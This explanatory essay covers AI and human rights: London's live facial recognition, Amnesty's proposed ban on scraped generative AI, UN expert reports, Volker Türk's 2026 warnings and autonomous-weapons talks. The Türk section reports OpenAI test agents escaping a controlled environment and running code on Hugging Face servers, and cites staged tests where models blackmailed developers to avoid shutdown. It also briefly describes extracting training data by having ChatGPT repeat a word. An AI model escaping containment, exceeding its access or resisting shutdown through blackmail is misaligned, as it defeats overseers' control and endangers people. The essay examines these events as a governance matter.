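London's Metropolitan Police is expanding its use of live face recognition. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, it mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force plans to put similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

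Mark Rowley, who heads the force, argues that policing will fail unless it uses technology to keep up with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The Home Office says in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that face recognition helps to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. One of the Croydon arrests led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender.

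Errors have also become much rarer. In 2019, University of Essex researchers reviewing the force's early trials could verify only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In the year to September 2025, the force reported 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. That pattern is hard to dismiss, although ten cases are too few to measure the bias precisely.

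Police also say they can use facial recognition to find missing and vulnerable people. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page lists safeguarding among its purposes but gives no count of people found. The best-known figure comes from India, where officials said in 2018 that Delhi police had matched nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. The police compared their records with photographs of children living in care homes and did not need to scan streets, so the result provides little evidence about whether live cameras are necessary.

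Other results are much less impressive. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. They got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology. Results depend on where the cameras are and who is on the watchlist. Even the Croydon total does not show how many arrests the same officers would have made without the cameras. A court would want that comparison to apply the proportionality part of the three-part test.

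Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using facial recognition until Parliament has legislated, which amounts to a moratorium, though the group also signed the 2021 letter. In November 2026, the government announced new rules, with an independent watchdog. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Police Reform Bill would set these rules for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The official who oversees police biometrics supports the plan but wants the safeguards defined. If the bill passes, British police will have the clearer legal basis that some campaigners said they lacked, and it will be harder for other campaigners to argue for a ban.

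### What better accuracy would fix

A more accurate system leads police to stop fewer innocent people and waste less time. It can also reduce racial bias if it improves for the groups on whom it works worst. These are large gains, and they weaken any argument for a ban that relies mainly on wrongful arrests.

The 2021 signatories had anticipated this, arguing that better data would only perfect the systems "as instruments of surveillance". An error-free camera would identify everyone at a banned march, and Glukhin's complaint was about being correctly identified. Better software does not address the fear of being watched, the use of photographs without consent, or the temptation to extend a watchlist from violent offenders to less serious cases.

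It also does not correct the watchlist. The Home Office has begun to set out how it would use live face recognition for civil immigration enforcement. In The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that errors in official records could get people wrongly flagged. If a record wrongly lists someone as having no right to stay, even a correct match will lead officers to a person who has done nothing wrong.

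The reply to the police's argument is sound, but it does not by itself justify a ban. A law could limit watchlists to serious crimes, forbid scanning at protests and make police immediately delete the templates of people who are not on a watchlist. Those limits would address many of the harms that remain even when the technology is accurate, as long as the government kept to them. The groups doubt that it would, and Hungary's example gives them some reason to.

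### From face databases to chatbots

In May 2026 Amnesty International applied the same reasoning to generative AI. Its briefing *Unlawful by design*, also available as *Violations in the Shell*, calls on states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built through "unlawful web scraping". Scraping means using software to copy web pages and images in bulk. "Standalone" covers products sold mainly as chatbots or image generators, but not generative features added to other products, such as word processors. Amnesty looked at the models behind ChatGPT, DALL-E, Gemini, Midjourney, Llama, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek, relying on academic studies, press reports and the companies' own documents.

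Its evidence of mass collection is strong. Up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT reportedly came from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages that covered at least 60 million web domains when OpenAI built GPT-3. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has boasted that the company can draw on hundreds of billions of publicly shared images. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney relied on LAION-5B, an index of billions of captioned pictures in which researchers found links to child sexual abuse material. Trained models can also reveal personal data. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to disclose sensitive training data by telling it to repeat the word "poem".

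Amnesty uses this evidence to argue for a ban. It says that people keep a right to privacy in information they have posted publicly, as UN bodies have said, and that collecting such information indiscriminately and without consent can never be proportionate. It argues that most large commercial systems cannot work without this collection and therefore depend on a violation, just as one-to-many face recognition depends on databases of faces taken without consent. Amnesty concludes that states should prohibit both. The briefing leaves developers a way to comply, because it treats scraping as unlawful where they neither disclose their sources nor exclude personal data. It also suggests smaller, specialized models as an alternative.

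Google, Stability AI, Midjourney and DeepSeek did not reply to Amnesty International's letters, according to the accompanying press release, *Global* (2026). Meta cited its commitment to the UN Guiding Principles but said it lacked time to answer in detail. Microsoft, Amazon and Intel replied to separate questions about environmental harm or discrimination. OpenAI said that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models not to answer requests for private information. Amnesty had not verified this and said that OpenAI's answer did not directly affect the findings. But the answer is directly relevant to Amnesty's own test of whether a developer keeps personal data out, so Amnesty would have done better to ask how well the filter works.

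The comparison with face recognition is also weaker than Amnesty suggests. Police keep a face database to identify the people in it, whereas a developer scrapes a blog mainly to teach a model how language works and usually has no interest in the blogger. No one is tracking the blogger's movements, though the blogger may still have a privacy claim, particularly if the model repeats personal details.

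European data-protection law lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Italy's data-protection authority accused OpenAI in January 2024 of breaking the law through scraping, and OpenAI replied that it did not need consent. In December 2024 the EU's data-protection authorities jointly accepted that training an AI model could sometimes rest on a legitimate interest. They added that regulators could order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. Such orders would give Amnesty some of what it wants, but each would apply to a single model and require an investigation first.

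Some of the briefing's technical evidence is old or careless. Much of the detail concerns GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Amnesty infers that newer models use similar data. That inference is probably right, but it does not show what filters companies apply now. The briefing also describes DALL-E as two different kinds of image model in different passages. The small models it recommends are often trained on scraped text too, or on the output of larger models.

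The scope of the ban is harder to defend. Amnesty would prohibit using a model in a chatbot but not in a word processor, a distinction that should not matter if the violation lies in how a company collected the data. A ban would also restrict the freedom of expression of everyone who uses these tools to write or find information, so it would itself have to pass the three-part test. Amnesty would need to show that narrower measures, such as filtering, disclosure, fines and orders to delete particular models, could not protect privacy well enough. In the briefing, Amnesty recommends several such measures alongside the ban but does not explain why they would fail without it.

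## The United Nations: expert reports, Türk's appeals and talks among states

Amnesty can call for a ban on some chatbots, but only governments can impose one, and a company banned in one country can still operate in another. Human-rights groups therefore also take their demands to the United Nations, where almost every state has a seat. They have won a lot of agreement there, but almost no binding law.

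### How a demand moves through the UN

A demand usually enters the UN through an expert report. A special rapporteur or the UN human rights office (OHCHR) publishes findings and recommendations and presents them to the Human Rights Council. The Council's members debate them and may pass a resolution, often to commission another report. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members vote, may then take up the subject, but like the Council, it can only recommend action. Binding rules require a treaty, which states must agree to negotiate and then ratify.

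Most demands get no further than a resolution. In 2021 OHCHR recommended banning AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law. In March 2024 the General Assembly took up a similar idea, adopting without a vote a US-drafted resolution that called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" such systems. But the Assembly did not name any systems, appoint anyone to decide which ones qualify, or set any consequence for states that ignore the request.

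Some subjects have reached treaty negotiations at the UN. Mexico proposed a convention on the rights of people with disabilities in 2001, and it took effect in 2008. Work on a treaty on human-rights abuses by companies, which could fill the gap that the UN Guiding Principles leave, has gone much more slowly. The Human Rights Council opened negotiations in 2014 over the opposition of the United States and the EU countries on the Council. After eleven rounds, governments had still not agreed on a text at the end of 2025.

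### Reports on racism and on courts

Ashwini K.P., the special rapporteur on racism, reported to the Council on AI and racial discrimination in 2024. Her main example was predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have patrolled one more heavily and so recorded more offences there. The software will predict more crime in that district, so police will send more patrols there and record still more offences. The claimants in the SyRI case had described the same loop in Dutch welfare checks.

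Ashwini K.P. also described medical tools that adjust a patient's risk score by race, and education software that often rates students from racial minorities as less likely to succeed. She asked states to legally require human-rights due diligence for all AI, with explicit checks for racial bias, and to consider banning systems with unacceptable risks. The report draws on existing research, so it explains how bias arises better than it shows how common it is.

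Margaret Satterthwaite, the special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, raised the use of AI in courts at the General Assembly in 2025. She accepted that AI could help with tasks like transcription and translation, but argued that the right to an independent tribunal includes access to a human judge. She also wanted judges, rather than ministries, to decide whether and how courts use AI. A government that chooses the software for ranking cases or drafting rulings could influence the results without instructing a judge.

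Both rapporteurs wanted governments to examine a system's likely harm before adopting it. OHCHR centred its June 2026 study of states' duties on this kind of due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. OHCHR's support gives the recommendation more weight inside the UN, but governments can still choose not to follow it.

### Türk's statements in 2026

Volker Türk, who heads OHCHR, raised similar concerns during the first half of 2026. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, he named inequity, bias and discrimination as the main risks. Sharma (2026), in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, reports that he asked companies to assess the effect on human rights when they design, launch and market a product, much as drug companies test medicines before sale. He also compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, which its maker could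 not control, and his example of the harm this can cause was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar.

On 7 July he spoke in Geneva at a new UN meeting on AI governance, held alongside the AI for Good summit. According to UNTV CH's *GENEVA / AI SAFETY ACCOUNTABILITY* (2026), he said that human oversight must not be a "rubber stamp" and that an identified person should have the competence, time, independence and power to change a system or stop it. This requirement is more exact than most official language on oversight, and an auditor could check whether it is met.

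Two months later, Türk went much further in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, calling advanced AI a possible "existential risk to humanity" (transcribed in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63*, 2026). He said he shared this worry with people inside the industry. He asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, but he did not list the red lines.

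In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly controlled environment and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. They gained full access to one server, according to *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026). The best-known cases of AI blackmail come from staged tests in which researchers gave a model a motive and compromising information. These tests show that a model can behave this way, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. A spokesperson for Türk's office told reporters that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to GDN Online.

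On 14 September Türk sent an open letter to states and AI developers. He asked the developers for a sector-wide due-diligence system with agreed safety standards and independent monitoring. He asked their host states to arrange technically competent checks of what AI agents can do and to require companies to report serious incidents. The states should also give inspectors access to models, documentation and test environments, according to RAPSI's *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам из-за беспрецедентных рисков со стороны ИИ* (2026), a Russian legal news report. Inspectors who can only use the finished product may never see what a model did during training.

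At the RightsX summit in Geneva on 19 November, Türk said that five companies owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that governance was "almost mediaeval". *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Ayobami, 2026) quotes him asking, about the chances of civilizational collapse, "who decides what chances we take?"

### Catastrophe as a human-rights matter

Human-rights groups had often treated talk of extinction as a distraction. In October 2023 more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Amnesty, complained that Britain's AI Safety Summit was neglecting people already affected by AI. Türk addressed both concerns in his letter, describing harm from surveillance and automated public services as already happening and catastrophe as a further threat to the same rights.

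The right to life provides a legal basis for this. The expert committee that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights said in 2018 that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years before the explosion, and in 2004 the court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act.

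A government that hosts a frontier AI company has also received warnings, some from the company's own staff. But the experts in Istanbul had identified one site and one physical process, whereas AI researchers disagree about how AI might cause a disaster and how likely that is. The duty to take reasonable precautions probably covers incident reporting and outside inspection, which are a small burden compared with the possible harm. It is much less clear that the duty would require a government to stop development, and the law does not specify what probability of disaster is tolerable.

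The new demand also shifts the red line from how AI is used to what a system can do. The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act mostly cover uses, such as social scoring, and a police force or company can comply by not using AI in that way. A developer could cross a line on capabilities in the laboratory, before anyone has used the product, so enforcement would have to begin during training. Human-rights law usually offers victims a remedy after a violation, which would be of little use after a catastrophe on this scale.

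More than 60 civil-society organizations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Türk has not gone as far as calling for one.

### How companies and states answered

Two days before Türk's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluation of models and more coordination between companies and between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Türk welcomed the essay but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". The companies and Türk both support independent checks, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme when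 a competitor pulls ahead.

Governments were divided before Türk wrote. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that countries were bringing competing proposals on AI to the Council that September. Türk had told the Council on 7 September that the need to govern AI was widely accepted, and asked "where is the action?", according to the UNOG Newsroom transcript. In his November speech, he said the world still had "no common rules to pace or steer AI development".

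### A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue

The UN's main response to AI so far has been to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. A UN advisory group had found "a global governance deficit" and complained that compliance often depended on goodwill. In September 2024 states agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

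The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarize existing research in an annual report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Its co-chairs write a summary, which states do not negotiate line by line or sign. Neither body can make rules, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to the "non-military domain".

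The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members. Its delegate said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The panel presented its first report, which warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD (2026), an institute that reports on UN meetings. Sonia Livingstone, a panel member, said that in many everyday settings, such as homes and schools, the evidence of human-rights violations was "much more compelling" than the evidence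 of benefits. She added that AI still held substantial promise in specialist fields.

Access Now asked the meeting for binding legal standards on surveillance technology and AI. Its *Oral Statement* (2026) also called for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human-rights and humanitarian law, "especially in contexts of conflict or war". The Dialogue was a poor place for the second request because states had excluded military AI from its remit. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 governments, made the milder request that AI governance be anchored in international human-rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

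The outcome was a summary of converging views. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, recorded broad agreement that AI holds promise if governments weigh its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Human rights and child protection were recurring themes. Five civil-society coalitions published their own account at the end of July, with recommendations for making later sessions more effective. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

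The Dialogue let rights groups speak, which the Council of Europe's drafting group had refused to do, but the Dialogue had no treaty text for them to influence. The panel may matter more, because its reports could make it harder for a government to say that a harm was unforeseeable, and in OHCHR's view, due diligence depends on what a state should have known.

### Autonomous weapons

The UN talks closest to producing binding law on AI concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic called for a ban in *Losing Humanity* in 2012, and the next year Human Rights Watch helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of such weapons until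 they had agreed on rules.

In 2014 the discussion moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members can add protocols on particular arms. Most states there now favour prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch wants prohibitions on all systems that operate without meaningful human control and on those that target people. It argues that software cannot judge whether a person is surrendering, or whether an attack is worth the expected civilian deaths. It also fears that no one would be answerable for an unlawful killing that neither the commander nor the programmer could foresee.

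The United States and Russia have long replied that existing humanitarian law is enough. This is awkward for the campaigners, who also say that existing law covers AI. They answer that the law of war assumes a human decision, and that a treaty should guarantee there is one. Supporters of the weapons add that machines do not panic or take revenge and might hit civilians less often. That is possible, and a treaty requiring human control could sometimes prevent the use of the more accurate weapon. But showing that machines hit civilians less often would take extensive evidence from real combat, which armies rarely publish.

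The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a protocol. Campaigners have also turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a text urging the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, voted against it, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

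In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft text in Geneva was ready to serve as a basis for negotiation. The expert group working on it had to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. In his September 2026 speech, Türk was still joining calls for an "urgent prohibition". He cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and that Ukraine had field-tested similar weapons.

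If consensus fails, willing states could negotiate on their own, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty has more than 160 parties. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would probably bind few of the armies closest to fielding them, at least at first, but it could still make the weapons harder to export and to defend in public.

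### The sovereignty objection

Governments that resist binding rules often argue that each country should regulate AI for itself. The United States takes this argument furthest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House accused international bodies of promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas that conflict with American values. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

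China has fewer objections. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported discussing AI within the UN and said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use it. But it asked AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposed using AI to interfere in their "social systems". On this view, the UN may coordinate AI policy, but outsiders should not use human rights to judge how a government runs its society.

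Many developing countries worry that richer ones will write the rules and keep the technology. In the Havana Declaration of 2023, the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back their development. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, told the Geneva Dialogue that existing commitments needed financing and measurable progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Rights groups can address much of this concern. Access Now asked for these countries' views to count alongside those of the leading AI powers, and for models open enough that poorer countries could build their own expertise.

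In reply to the American and Chinese objections, campaigners say that states accepted these duties themselves. The United States and China have each ratified only one of the two main covenants, but both have ratified the convention against racial discrimination, so Ashwini K.P.'s findings concern obligations that both have accepted. In the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (December 2024), states affirmed that human-rights law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI.

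The reply works better against a government that denies having the duty than against one that accepts the duty but refuses to let a UN body say what it requires. Washington can accept the duty and reject the UN body's reading of it without contradicting itself, and no international court can compel it to allow outside inspection of AI laboratories without its consent.

The other reply is that AI's effects cross borders. People in one country use models trained by a company in another, and an agent that escapes its test environment can reach servers anywhere. Türk wrote in his letter that no country can govern the technology alone. This is a strong argument for cooperation, but governments can cooperate without the UN. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, for instance, members agreed to move from separate national rules on children's safety towards a common framework among advanced economies,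 according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Small groups can agree faster, but they leave out most of the people the technology affects.

Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", states had met earlier dangers by agreeing to rules and building institutions (UN News, 2025). These examples show that governments will accept limits on their sovereignty, and even foreign inspectors, when they think the alternative is worse. But the United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas on AI the United States has so far used its influence at the UN mainly to resist common rules.
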